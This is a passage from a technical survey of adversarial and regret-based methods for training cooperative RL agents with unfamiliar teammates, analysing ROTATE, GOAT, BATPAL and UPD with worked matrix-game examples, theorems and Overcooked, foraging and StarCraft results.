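| **S** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

S stands for sabotage, and it ends the game at once. Consider a "grudging" teammate that plays H until its partner plays something else and then plays S. Compare it with a "steady" teammate that always plays H, when the trained agent always plays T:

| | Steady teammate | Grudging teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Return with its best partner | 5 | 5 |
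| Return with the trained agent | 0 | −1 |
| Regret | 5 | 6 |
| Objective with weight $\lambda$ | $5+5\lambda$ | $6+5\lambda$ |

The grudging teammate is one point ahead at every $\lambda$. Its best partner always plays H and never triggers the sabotage, so the sabotage does not reduce the teammate's competence.

The same teammate satisfies the best-response constraint. Lauffer and colleagues judge a best response by its expected return from the initial states. With a partner who always plays H, the grudging teammate earns 5, the maximum in this game, so it is a best response to that partner regardless of what it would do after a T.

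RPG's partner-play gives some protection that the formal constraint lacks. If the adversary plays a small share of its games with a trained agent that opens with T, playing S loses points in those games and a more forgiving policy does better. But this protection covers only the situations that the adversary reaches with its manipulator or with the current trained agent.

An example with two teammates of each kind shows how grudges hurt the trained agent. Suppose one steady teammate always plays H and the other always plays T. The agent can open at random and then copy its teammate, which earns 4.5 on average with either one. If both teammates hold grudges, one wrong opening ends the game a round later. The agent can then guarantee no more than 2, and copying the teammate after a wrong opening never helps, so training does not reward learning to adapt.

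Wang and colleagues treat sabotage as a property of the training objective rather than the behaviour. They describe a robot chef in a narrow corridor kitchen that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. The stop could be a side effect of training for safety. It could also result from training to maximise regret, because halting hurts an agent that comes too close without reducing performance with a partner who keeps clear. They call it sabotage only in the second case. The distinction makes sense for designing objectives, but a trained agent facing the halted robot has the same problem in both cases.

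Wang and colleagues also view harm more narrowly than earlier work on handshakes, which described sabotage as lowering the return with unfamiliar partners. They think the teammate should aim for a low return with the trained agent, provided that some other partner could have done well from the same position. The trained agent then has a convention to learn.

### Judging competence from the states play reaches

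ROTATE therefore also measures regret and competence from states in the middle of the game. Let $V(s;\pi,\sigma)$ be the expected remaining return when $\pi$ and $\sigma$ continue from state $s$. The best response $\mathrm{BR}(\sigma)$ must now maximize this return from every such state. The relevant states are those the teammate visits with its best response, distributed as $p_{\mathrm{SP}}$, and those it visits with the trained agent, distributed as $p_{\mathrm{XP}}$.

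The objective averages regret over an equal mixture of the two and adds a competence term for each, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Collecting the terms gives

$$\begin{aligned}J(\sigma)=\;&\mathbb E_{s\sim p_{\mathrm{XP}}}\left[(1+\lambda_1)V(s;\mathrm{BR}(\sigma),\sigma)-V(s;\pi,\sigma)\right]\\&+\mathbb E_{s\sim p_{\mathrm{SP}}}\left[(1+\lambda_2)V(s;\mathrm{BR}(\sigma),\sigma)-V(s;\pi,\sigma)\right].\end{aligned}$$

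Suppose that in some state reached with the trained agent, an act of sabotage takes $d$ points from every possible partner. The teammate gains $d$ through the last term of the first line and loses $(1+\lambda_1)d$ through the term before it, a net loss of $\lambda_1d$. Sabotage benefits the teammate only if it takes more points from the trained agent than from the best partner, or if it changes which states the players visit.

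The five-round game shows both effects. Take the same two teammates and the agent that always plays T, and average the remaining return over the states visited, without discounting:

| Average remaining return | Steady teammate | Grudging teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Best partner, from states visited with the trained agent | 3 | 2 |
| Trained agent, from the same states | 0 | −1 |
| Best partner, from states visited with the best partner | 3 | 3 |
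| Trained agent, from the same states | 0 | −0.8 |

The objective is $6+3\lambda_1+3\lambda_2$ for the steady teammate and $6.8+2\lambda_1+3\lambda_2$ for the grudging one. The grudging teammate scores higher when $\lambda_1$ is below 0.8, and the steady one scores higher when it is above 0.8. So moving regret into the middle of the game is not enough to rule out the grudge unless the competence weight, $\lambda_1$, is also large enough. The other weight, $\lambda_2$, does not affect the comparison, because the grudge never appears in play with the best partner.

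Training results in this game agree fairly well. Wang and colleagues measured the probability of S in all 341 states where the game could still continue. When training measured regret only from the start and had no competence term, there were more than a third of the states in which the final teammate almost always played S. With ROTATE's objective, the probability was near zero in every state.

When they varied the weights, ROTATE's objective brought the average probability of sabotage to zero with $\lambda_1=3$ and $\lambda_2=0$, but left it at 0.08 with $\lambda_1=0$ and $\lambda_2=5$. With the start-state objective, it was still 0.21 at $\lambda=5$. In an exact solution, the start-state weight $\lambda$ should have no effect on a grudge, but it probably had some in training because a partner that is still exploring sometimes deviates by accident, and the pair then loses points.

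Theorem 2 extends the competence guarantee to visited states. With $\Lambda=\lambda_1+\lambda_2$, a teammate that maximises $J$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\nu}\left[V(s;\mathrm{BR}(\sigma),\sigma)\right]\ge\frac{\Lambda R_\mu^{\max}+2R_U^{\min}}{\Lambda+2}.$$

The distribution $\nu$ gives weight $(\lambda_1+1)/(\Lambda+2)$ to the states visited with the trained agent and the rest to those visited with the best response. $R_\mu^{\max}$ is the highest average competence any teammate can reach, with the two sets of states weighted in proportion to $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. $R_U^{\min}$ is the lowest average return the trained agent can get with any teammate, with the two sets weighted equally. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both 4 and $R_U^{\min}$ is 0, the teammate must reach at least 80 per cent of $R_\mu^{\max}$.

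The theorem only guarantees an average, so it doesn't ensure that the teammate is competent in each visited state. In the five-round game with both weights at 4, $R_\mu^{\max}$ is 3 and $R_U^{\min}$ is −1, so the theorem requires an average of 2.2. The grudging teammate averages 2.5, so it would meet the guarantee even though the best possible partner gets −1 in one of the two states the teammate reaches with the trained agent. The objective still rejects this teammate at those weights. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact maximum, which deep learning cannot guarantee.

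### How competence differs from best response

Wang and colleagues argue that neither condition implies the other. The grudging teammate is a best response to someone and yet incompetent in a state it visits. Action Y shows the converse, since it reaches a return of 1 with partner A but X earns more in either row, so Y is a best response to nobody. Some cases from earlier sections fall on the two sides in the same way:

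| Teammate | Best response to some partner? | Competent? |
|---|---|---|
| Plays H, then S after a T | Yes | At the start, but not after the T |
| Plays Y in the X/Y game | No | Yes, for a threshold up to 1 |
| Plays C where E always pays 1 and C pays at most 0.9 | No | Yes, for a threshold up to 0.9 |
| Stands idle in a kitchen that needs two cooks | Yes, to another idle cook | No, for any threshold above 0 |

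The last row matters most for training. The best-response constraint alone allows a cook to stand idle when no other action would earn more. Requiring competence rules this out, because even the best partner gets nothing from an idle cook. It also rules out a saboteur whose actions were a best response only to a partner that played the disastrous row Z.

The third row shows a different kind of gain, in that a competence threshold allows partners to play slightly worse than the best play, as real teammates often do.

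The competence condition requires someone to choose a threshold, while the best-response constraint does not. In the X/Y game, a threshold of 1 admits a teammate that gives up four of the five available points. Competence also relies on a shared return. In a mixed-motive game, a policy that does well for itself with some partner may be hostile or helpful to the other player, and Wang and colleagues don't define the condition for such games.

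### The training loop

ROTATE alternates between making a new teammate and training the agent. One round goes as follows:

1. Freeze the trained agent, and start a new teammate and a new best-response partner from random parameters.
2. Play the teammate with each of the two, the partner and the trained agent, from the normal start of the game.
3. Save states from these games and swap the companions. The partner takes over in states that the trained agent reached, and the trained agent takes over in states that the partner reached.
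4. Train the partner to raise the return. Train the teammate to raise the return with the partner and lower it with the trained agent, using the weights in $J$. Repeat from step 2 until the round's training budget runs out.
5. Freeze the finished teammate and add it to a buffer that holds all earlier ones.
6. Train the agent to raise its return with teammates drawn from the buffer with equal probability.

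The swap in step 3 trains teammates to remain competent after a surprise. It also discourages handshakes, because every state can occur in play with either the partner or the trained agent. If the simulator can't restart from a saved state, researchers can let one pair play until a random moment and then switch companions. This resembles CoMeDi's mixed-play, but without the random mixing of policies before the switch.

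Every state in a game between the teammate and the trained agent counts as a possible starting point, and the rest of that game serves as the continuation from that state. The tenth move belongs to the continuation of each of the first ten states, so the algorithm counts it ten times. This saves a good deal of computation because the algorithm doesn't have to replay the game from each state. It needs extra play only for the swapped games.

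ROTATE's update is simpler than RPG's because it does not differentiate through another agent's learning. ROTATE uses ordinary PPO and treats the best response and the distribution of visited states as fixed during each update. Both actually change as the teammate changes, so the update only approximates the gradient of $J$.

Wang and colleagues deliberately draw teammates with equal probability, because concentrating on the worst teammate could keep the agent stuck with partners whose conventions conflict so badly that no single policy suits them all. Only the generator is adversarial, and it can produce a convention again if the agent still can't handle it. Without the buffer, average scores fell in every task except Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen in which each cook can work alone.

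Swapping in a partner halfway through a game is harder when players can't see everything, because the new partner has no record of what came before. For a foraging game with a limited field of view, Wang and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the hidden state and gave that estimate to all the agents. ROTATE then scored 0.89, compared with 0.75 when each agent relied on its own memory and 0.70 for CoMeDi.

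### Six tasks and six baselines

The main experiment used five Overcooked kitchens and Level-Based Foraging, in which two agents collect three apples on a seven-by-seven grid and must lift each apple together. Wang and colleagues ran each method six times and tested the agents on each task with 9 to 13 held-out partners, the mix of trained and hand-written ones described in the first section.

Besides CoMeDi, BRDiv and a version of PAIRED with a teammate in place of the maze, the baselines included:

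- Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which trains many self-play pairs and keeps saved versions from different stages of their training.
- COLE, which keeps adding policies trained with the members of its population that are hardest to work with.
- Minimax return, which runs ROTATE's loop with teammates that only try to lower the trained agent's return.

The minimax baseline is a useful comparison because it shares ROTATE's buffer and also alternates between training the teammate and training the agent. Apart from separately tuned settings, only the adversary's objective differs. In the table, the mean is the percentage of apples eaten in foraging and the return in Overcooked, where a dish earns 20 points. The worst case is the lowest score with any held-out partner, as a fraction of the best known score with that partner.

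| Task | ROTATE, mean | CoMeDi, mean | Minimax, mean | ROTATE, worst case | CoMeDi, worst case | Minimax, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 | 19.0 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 107.9 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 258.6 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 64.6 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 77.9 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
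| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 36.3 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

ROTATE had the highest mean and worst case of all seven methods in five of the six tasks. Its lead over minimax return was largest in foraging and Forced Coordination, the two tasks where neither player can score alone.

ROTATE's lead over CoMeDi, the strongest diversity method, is less certain. Wang and colleagues also estimated how often a random ROTATE run beats a random run of another method with a random partner. The confidence interval included one half against CoMeDi in the Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, and against PAIRED in Counter Circuit, so ROTATE was not clearly better in those comparisons. In the first two kitchens, CoMeDi's high average came largely from partners trained by ordinary self-play, while ROTATE's scores were more even across partners. This is why the gap between the two methods in the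 Coordination Ring is small on average but large in the worst case.

### Where minimax training won

Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate half of the kitchen with everything needed to make soup. The cooks share only the pots, which are on the counter between them. In the best teams, the cook on the left delivers the soup because the delivery window is close, and the cook on the right fills the pots because the onions are close. But two cooks who ignore each other can still score well.

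Wang and colleagues watched the trained minimax policies and found that the adversary could not push the agent's score to zero or stop it from learning to cook alone, so the agent could still learn from a hostile teammate. This self-reliance helped it with hand-written partners that do only one job and with the somewhat uncooperative partners from BRDiv. The agent did less well with the cooperative self-play partners.

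ROTATE may also have performed below its potential in this kitchen. The measured regret stayed below zero from the eighth of its 30 rounds onwards. True regret can't be negative, since the best partner by definition does at least as well as the trained agent. A negative figure means that the new partner hadn't caught up with the trained agent by the end of the round, so the regret signal was wrong. The researchers attribute this partly to the agent's growing robustness and partly to too little training in each round.

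Minimax training has a real but modest advantage here. The confidence intervals for the two average returns don't overlap, but a ROTATE run has an estimated 0.44 chance of beating a minimax run, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.52.

### How much cooperation to demand

The best competence weights depend on the task. Raising them generally increased the agent's score with its training teammates, as expected with more helpful teammates. Scores with held-out partners kept improving at higher weights in foraging, the Cramped Room and the Coordination Ring, but peaked at intermediate weights in the other three kitchens. A teammate trained with a high competence weight has less freedom to cause regret, so it may expose fewer of the agent's weaknesses.

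The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ varied by task in the final experiments. For example, they were 2 and 4 in Counter Circuit, 10 and 10 in the Coordination Ring, and 9 and 0 in Asymmetric Advantages. Anyone using ROTATE on a new task would have to find these values by trial and error.

The case for judging competence mid-game is stronger in the H/T/S game than in the larger tasks. Regret measured only from the start, without a competence term, did worse than ROTATE everywhere except Asymmetric Advantages. Adding the start-state competence term closed part of the gap in four of the six tasks. Wang and colleagues accept that the simpler bound is enough to reduce sabotage in these tasks. They expect the full objective to matter more elsewhere, but they haven't tested it on a larger task designed to reward mid-game sabotage.

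They also looked for sabotage in the teammates themselves. In Counter Circuit they grouped the teammates by behaviour and found seven conventions, including cooks who pass onions across the counter, cooks who receive them and cooks who do everything alone. None blocked the way or hoarded ingredients. In foraging, however, two of the 30 teammates ended up standing idle and scored zero with everyone. The competence terms in the objective are meant to prevent this, but training failed to find a good solution for those two.

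A test for handshakes replaced a growing share of the best partner's moves with random ones. If a teammate punishes any departure from an expected sequence, the score should collapse after a few random moves. In Counter Circuit, the average score was 140.6 with no random moves, 140.4 with a tenth of the moves random, and 102.3 with half. A game lasts 400 steps, so a tenth is about 40 random moves, and the average would have dropped if many teammates were this strict. The average could still hide a few such teammates, or one that reacts only to a single rare signal.

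### Errors in the best response

ROTATE depends on its best-response partner more than most methods do, because it measures both regret and competence against that partner. If the partner is poor, a teammate that is merely hard to work with looks incompetent, and the algorithm underestimates the agent's regret. Wang and colleagues checked the partners of five teammates in each of two tasks by training new ones for twice as long. The differences were tiny in foraging. In Counter Circuit they averaged only 0.9 points, but individual differences ranged from 23 points in favour of the new partner to 29 in favour of the old one. Regret there typically peaked at 25 to 50 points, so errors of this size could change which teammate looks most useful.

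The new partners also learned from scratch by reinforcement learning, so they can share a bias with the old ones. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark whose corresponding author also led ROTATE, reports that this kind of training underestimates best-response returns. For ROTATE's evaluation, Wang and colleagues raised the reference score for a held-out partner whenever any tested policy beat it. This helps, but the normalised scores are still too high for any partner whose best response nobody has found.

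### Human proxies and the missing comparison

No people took part in the ROTATE experiments. Wang and colleagues instead used agents trained to imitate recorded human play in the five kitchens, and divided each score by what two such agents achieve together:

| Kitchen | ROTATE | CoMeDi | Minimax return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
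| Counter Circuit | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

ROTATE had the highest average in only two kitchens, but no baseline was significantly better in any kitchen. CoMeDi was close to ROTATE except in Asymmetric Advantages. Imitators are a limited substitute for people because, when a partner confuses them, they don't change their behaviour as a person might.

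The held-out partners in the main experiment were designed to be cooperative. Wang and colleagues tuned the BRDiv partners to exclude any that did well with their own partner but scored almost nothing with others. ROTATE's worst-case scores therefore measure how it performs with partners acting in good faith, and are little evidence of how it would perform with a real saboteur.

RPG was not among the baselines, so these results don't show whether requiring competence trains a more robust agent than requiring a best response. Comparing the two projects' published scores doesn't show this either, because they used different partners, training budgets and learning algorithms. *JaxAHT* also omits RPG, but it tunes ROTATE, CoMeDi and BRDiv separately and tests them with the same partners under controlled computing budgets in foraging, Overcooked and Hanabi. It finds that no algorithm is consistently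 the best, so ROTATE's five wins in six tasks may overstate its advantage.

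## Adversaries limited by a model of plausible partners or a reference team

Best-response and competence constraints judge a teammate by the return it could reach with the right partner. Two other methods rely instead on an existing collection of cooperative games or an already trained team. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang et al., 2025) lets the adversary choose only among partners that a generative model trained on such games can imitate. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) sorts adversaries by how much damage they do to a reference team.

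### Choosing a partner from a frozen model

Chaudhary and colleagues call their method GOAT (Generative Online Adversarial Training). For Overcooked, they start with a population of agents from MEP, a method that rewards agents for varied behaviour. They record 100,000 games between these agents and train a variational autoencoder on the recordings. Its encoder compresses a game into a latent vector of 16 numbers, and its decoder predicts a player's next action from that vector and the game so far. A penalty keeps the latent vectors close to a standard normal distribution, so that a vector drawn at random from that distribution should also decode into a usable partner.

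From then on the decoder's weights stay fixed. Let $\sigma_z$ be the partner policy that the decoder produces from the latent vector $z$. Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a random vector, which the adversary, a small network, turns into a latent vector $z$.
2. Decode $z$ into the partner $\sigma_z$.
3. Play $\sigma_z$ with a copy of itself.
4. Play $\sigma_z$ with the trained agent $\pi$.
5. Update the adversary to raise the estimated regret, and the trained agent to lower it.

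The estimate is the partner's self-play return minus its return with the trained agent:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CR}}(\pi,\sigma_z)=U(\sigma_z,\sigma_z)-U(\pi,\sigma_z).$$

The trained agent can't influence the first term, so it can lower regret only by earning more reward. The adversary makes one decision per game and never picks an action in the kitchen, so it can't learn a new way to sabotage the task, although it can find one that the decoder already produces.

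### Self-play as a substitute for the best response

ROTATE measures cooperative regret by training a new best-response partner for every teammate. Doing this in GOAT would take a great deal of compute because the adversary keeps changing $z$. GOAT needs only a second set of games, in which the partner plays with a copy of itself.

The copy is one of the policies that the best response could have been, so

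$$U(\sigma_z,\sigma_z)\le U(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma_z),\sigma_z).$$

Apart from sampling error, the estimate can therefore be too low but never too high. A positive estimate shows that the agent could do better with this partner, but an estimate of zero doesn't rule this out.

The error is largest for partners who need a teammate who behaves differently from them. In the earlier example, where two agents must fetch different objects, a teammate who always takes the first object earns 0 with a copy of itself and 1 with its best response. If the trained agent also always takes the first object, its true regret is 1 but the estimate is 0, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing this teammate and the weakness goes undetected. A cook who only fills pots and never delivers soup poses the same problem. GOAT probably suffers less from this, because agents that learned through self-play tend to work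 well with their copies.

### Results in a matrix game and with people

Chaudhary and colleagues first tested GOAT in a one-step matrix game with several separate groups of matching actions, some with higher payoffs than others. Self-play, MEP and another diversity method, TrajeDi, converged on only some of the groups. CoMeDi found them all and gave the best one the most probability, but gave the rest about equal probability. GOAT also found all the groups, and gave less probability to those with low payoffs.

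However, GOAT's decoder had learned from CoMeDi's policies, so CoMeDi had already found the groups. GOAT added the weighting, which follows from the regret objective because a convention with a low reward can cause only a little regret.

Chaudhary and colleagues recruited 40 people online to play Overcooked. Each played one round with each of six agents, in random order. The two kitchens were Counter Circuit and Multi-Strategy Counter, where the cooks can make soup from onions or tomatoes. Besides GOAT, the agents came from MEP, CoMeDi, Fictitious Co-Play, training with an imitator of human play, and GAMMA. GAMMA is the most useful comparison because it trains an agent with the same kind of generative model as GOAT but draws the latent vectors at random.

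In Multi-Strategy Counter, GOAT's average score with people was 38 per cent higher than the previous best method's. In Counter Circuit, its score didn't differ significantly from GAMMA's ($p=0.349$) or MEP's ($p=1.0$). Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three scored close to the maximum possible there, which would leave little for an adversary to improve.

The reported significance levels are hard to believe. For GOAT against CoMeDi in Multi-Strategy Counter, the $p$-value is $9.5\times10^{-181}$. Forty people who each play one round per agent could produce such a value only if their scores hardly varied. The test probably treated many related measurements as independent. The 38 per cent gain may well be real, but the published statistics don't show how uncertain it is.

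### Whether a frozen model can sabotage

Chaudhary and colleagues claim that their generative model, by design, cannot produce self-sabotage or handshakes, but one of their experiments shows that it can produce a useless partner, which stood still in a corner. In that experiment, they kept the frozen decoder but trained the adversary to minimise the trained agent's return instead of raising its regret. The adversary mostly stayed in one region of the latent space, and the resulting agent did worse than GOAT's agent when paired with an imitator of human play.

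The regret objective steers the adversary away from such partners. Two idle cooks earn 0 together, so the estimated regret of an idle cook is at most 0, and negative if the trained agent can cook alone. Chaudhary and colleagues accept that the frozen model alone doesn't ensure productive partners, which makes their stronger claim about sabotage hard to defend.

Regret does not provide such protection against handshakes. A cook who works well with a copy but blocks the plates for everyone else has high self-play and low cross-play scores, the combination the adversary searches for. Protection against handshakes then depends on whether the decoder can produce this cook.

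That depends first on the recorded games. MEP doesn't reward low cross-play, so its agents have no incentive to develop handshakes. RPG's developers found that CoMeDi's agents can block the plate dispenser when they meet an unfamiliar partner. A decoder that learned from mixed games between such agents could reproduce the blocking, and the adversary would then seek it out. CoMeDi's data didn't cause this problem in the matrix game, but that game has only one move, so agents have no earlier signal to react to.

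Unusual latent vectors are another possible source of sabotage. The adversary can move away from the region that the decoder saw in training. Chaudhary and colleagues limit this with hard bounds and a penalty on drifting away from the standard normal distribution, which has a weight of 0.1. Shifting the mean of one latent coordinate by $m$ standard deviations costs

$$0.1\times\frac{m^2}{2}=0.05m^2.$$

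A shift of ten standard deviations carries a penalty of 5 points. If the penalty and the game score use the same scale, that is a quarter of the usual reward for one dish. Typical vectors in 16 dimensions lie only about four units from the centre, so the adversary could gain by going well beyond them. The decoder's behaviour there is unknown. Chaudhary and colleagues tested a simpler case, a matrix game with a two-dimensional latent space. As they moved between latent vectors, the decoder produced only actions that the recorded policies had used. This supports their claim for vectors between the known ones, but is little evidence about vectors far outside them.

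An ordinary latent vector can still lead to strange behaviour, because the decoder's output also depends on the game so far. If the trained agent does something that no MEP agent did, the decoder has to extrapolate how a cooperative cook would respond. To test for handshakes directly, one could decode many of the vectors the adversary chose, have each resulting partner play with a copy of itself, and replace the copy with the trained agent at random moments. If a partner stops working after the switch in positions where it would have kept cooking with its copy, it is probably using a handshake.

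### Grading adversaries by a reference team

Kazari and Dán's method, BATPAL (Bayesian Type-Partitioned Adversarial Learning), is for teams in which one member may break down or come under an attacker's control. The other members don't know whether this has happened, to which member, or what the attacker wants. Here $\pi$ stands for the healthy members' combined policies and $\sigma$ for the compromised member's policy.

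BATPAL begins by training a cooperative team without any adversary. This reference team follows $\pi_0$ and earns $V_{\max}$. Suppose an adversary takes over agent $v$ while the others keep following $\pi_0$, and let $V^v_{\min}$ be the lowest return it can cause. The severity of an adversary's policy is then

$$\eta(\sigma)=\frac{V_{\max}-U(\pi_0,\sigma)}{V_{\max}-V^v_{\min}},$$

which is 0 if it does no harm and 1 if it does as much harm as possible. Kazari and Dán divide this range into $K$ equal bands. An adversary's type consists of the agent it controls and its severity band. In Spread, a task in which three agents have to cover three landmarks, they used −50 for $V_{\max}$ and −130 for $V^v_{\min}$. With four bands, the mildest adversaries leave the reference team with a return between −70 and −50, and the harshest with −130 to −110.

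Severity is measured with the reference team, but the adversary trains to hurt the team that is currently learning. If $C_{v,k}$ contains the policies for agent $v$ in band $k$, the learning team's aim at the start of an episode is, in outline,

$$\max_\pi\left[p_0U(\pi)+\sum_{v,k}p_{v,k}\min_{\sigma\in C_{v,k}}U(\pi,\sigma)\right],$$

where $U(\pi)$ is the return without an adversary and the $p$'s are the probabilities of the types. With one band, each compromised agent contributes a single worst case over all its policies. With more bands, the team prepares for the worst adversary in each band and averages the results.

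This is a Bayesian game, in which players have private types and hold beliefs about each other's types. The type is drawn before the episode and stays fixed. The healthy agents start with the probabilities above and update them as they watch their teammates. Kazari and Dán look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every player does the best it can at each point given its beliefs, and the beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. In practice, a recurrent network learns to predict the type from what an agent has seen, and the agent's policy takes this prediction as an extra input.

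### A constraint that lives in another game

To find the worst adversary in a band with limits $l$ and $h$, BATPAL solves

$$\min_\sigma U(\pi,\sigma)\quad\text{subject to}\quad l\le U(\pi_0,\sigma)\le h.$$

Kazari and Dán call this externally constrained reinforcement learning. In ordinary constrained learning, such as teaching a robot to work without overheating, the reward and the constraint are computed from the same episodes. In BATPAL, the adversary has to play two sets of games, one with the learning team for the objective and one with the reference team for the constraint.

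The algorithm replaces the constraint with a barrier that rises without limit near the edges of the band:

$$\min_\sigma\left[U(\pi,\sigma)-\lambda\log\left(U(\pi_0,\sigma)-l\right)-\lambda\log\left(h-U(\pi_0,\sigma)\right)\right].$$

Kazari and Dán prove that, with the healthy team's policies fixed, gradient descent on this objective gets arbitrarily close to a point where the gradient is zero, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. As $\lambda$ shrinks, this point approaches one that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. The proof requires a starting policy inside the band, enough sampled games, suitably chosen step sizes, smooth policies, unbiased estimates and a gradient that doesn't vanish near the band's edges.

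The theorem guarantees a stationary point for the adversary, which may not be the worst adversary in the band. It doesn't cover the algorithm in the experiments, which uses PPO's clipping instead of the computed step sizes and pushes an adversary back whenever it leaves its band. It also doesn't cover the healthy agents learning at the same time. Kazari and Dán cite convergence results for simpler games and show learning curves that level off.

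They also prove a bound on regret. A team trained for the worst case in band $k$ has a regret of at most

$$\frac kK\left(V_{\max}-V^v_{\min}\right)$$

with any adversary in that band. In Spread, this comes to 20 points for the mildest band and 80 for the harshest. But the reference team satisfies the same bound with no robust training at all. By definition, an adversary in band $k$ can't push it further than this below $V_{\max}$, and no team can do better than $V_{\max}$. The bound also applies to a team trained for one band, whereas BATPAL trains one team for every band.

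### Results against minimax-style baselines

Kazari and Dán used four bands and tested BATPAL in Spread, Level-Based Foraging with five agents, and two StarCraft battles with five and ten agents. Three of the baselines are trained against worst-case attacks. EIR-MAPPO also maintains beliefs about which teammate has become adversarial, but is trained only for worst-case adversaries. In Gen-Maxmin, a worst-case attacker controls the agent at half of the time steps. RAP uses a population of minimax adversaries in training.

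The table gives results under an attack that minimises the team's reward. The "Known attack" team was trained specifically against this attack, and the other teams did not encounter it in training. The StarCraft figures are win rates, and the others are normalised scores.

| Task | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | No defence | Known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
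| Spread | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| StarCraft, 5 agents | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| StarCraft, 10 agents | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.87 |

Two other new attacks are designed to do damage while looking fairly normal. Across all three attacks and four tasks, BATPAL beat the other defences in 11 of 12 comparisons. A team that can recognise an attack doesn't have to play defensively all the time, and BATPAL also kept its ordinary performance when there was no attack. It scored 1.00 in foraging, compared with 0.59 for EIR-MAPPO, 0.79 for Gen-Maxmin and 0.71 for RAP.

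BATPAL no longer led in an additional StarCraft battle with eleven agents. It won 29 per cent of games against the adversary from EIR-MAPPO's training, while EIR-MAPPO won 51 per cent and RAP won 49 per cent.

In the five-agent battle, removing the beliefs cut the win rate against the reward-minimising attack from 0.72 to 0.33. The win rate was also only 0.34 when the policy received the true type during training, probably because a severity band gives too little information about how a new attack will behave. Training on four ready-made attacks instead of the severity bands gave 0.42. The win rate was 0.16 with three bands and 0.79 with five.

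Kazari and Dán tested every method against the same ten attack policies. They don't report training a new attacker against each finished team, which is the test that the defended Go programs failed. Their results show only that BATPAL performs well against a varied set of existing attacks.

### Severity does not separate sabotage from a different convention

An adversary's severity depends on the reference team's conventions. If the self-play agent from the Cramped Room were the reference team, the counterclockwise cook, who cut its score from 240 to 4.6, would have a severity of 0.98, and the plate blocker, who cut it to 0, a severity of 1. With four bands, both would be in the harshest one. BATPAL would then train with whichever policy in that band hurt the learning agent most, so the agent would have no reason to learn to walk the other way as long as the blocker held the score at 0.

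Mild adversaries can also be saboteurs. Kazari and Dán prove that every band contains at least one policy by mixing the most harmful policy with the cooperative one in varying proportions. Such mixtures model an intermittent fault well, but a policy trained against them doesn't learn a new convention.

In the first cooperative matrix game, C matches A, D matches B and E takes a point from both players. Suppose, for example, that the reference team plays A and C, and there are two severity bands. D leaves the reference agent with 0, as does an adversary that plays C half the time and E half the time, so both belong to the milder band.

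| Trained agent | Return with D | Return with half C, half E |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 |
| A and B equally | 0.5 | −0.25 |

An agent that always plays A gets a payoff of at least 0 against any adversary in this band. Worst-case training against the band therefore keeps the agent playing A, the reference convention. Under the best-response constraint, the agent would instead learn to play the equal mixture.

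### Choosing partners by how much the agent can learn

*Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto et al., 2025) introduces UPD, a method that makes partners from the trained agent itself, without a population or a reference team. At each step, a partner acts at random with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise follows the agent's current policy. The random actions may be biased towards particular moves, such as going left. UPD generates 8,192 partners with different settings, plays ten games with each, and trains the agent with the 512 whose returns vary most.

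The idea is that returns hardly vary when the agent always fails or always succeeds, so high variance should indicate partners of middling difficulty. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also tried choosing the partners with the lowest returns. In Overcooked, this favoured partners that acted almost at random, and learning stalled. Earlier methods could prioritise difficult partners safely because they chose from a fixed population, which limited how bad a partner could be.

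Variance is an imperfect sign of what an agent can learn. In the lever game, if an agent pulls lever 3 and its partner picks lever 3 or 4 by coin toss, the agent's reward has the highest possible variance, although no policy can do better with that partner. If the partner always pulls lever 4, the reward has no variance, although the agent could raise it from 0 to 1 by switching to lever 4.

UPD averaged 94.4 points over five Overcooked kitchens with unfamiliar partners, compared with 76.8 for E3T, an earlier method with a fixed share of random actions. Without selection by variance, UPD still averaged 90.0, so most of the gain came from the wider range of partners. In a study with twelve people, UPD's agents scored significantly higher than agents trained with self-play, MEP and E3T.

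### What each limit admits

The table compares these methods with the requirement that a policy be optimal for some partner.

| Partner | Optimal for some partner? | GOAT | BATPAL | UPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows an unfamiliar convention | Yes, if it plays that convention perfectly | Only if the decoder can produce it | Yes, perhaps at high severity | Only as noise around the agent's own play |
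| Sabotages when helping always pays more | No | Possible, but regret usually discourages it | Yes | Only through random actions |
| Cooperates after a handshake and sabotages otherwise | Yes | If the decoder can produce it | Yes | Only if the agent itself does so |
| Cooperates but makes costly random mistakes | No | Yes, if the recorded games contain them | Yes, often at low severity | Yes |

Together, BATPAL's bands contain every harmful policy, so it allows every adversary that minimax training allows. It differs from minimax training in how much weight the team gives to mild and severe adversaries. It is therefore a better choice than a best-response constraint when teammates may be faulty or hostile.

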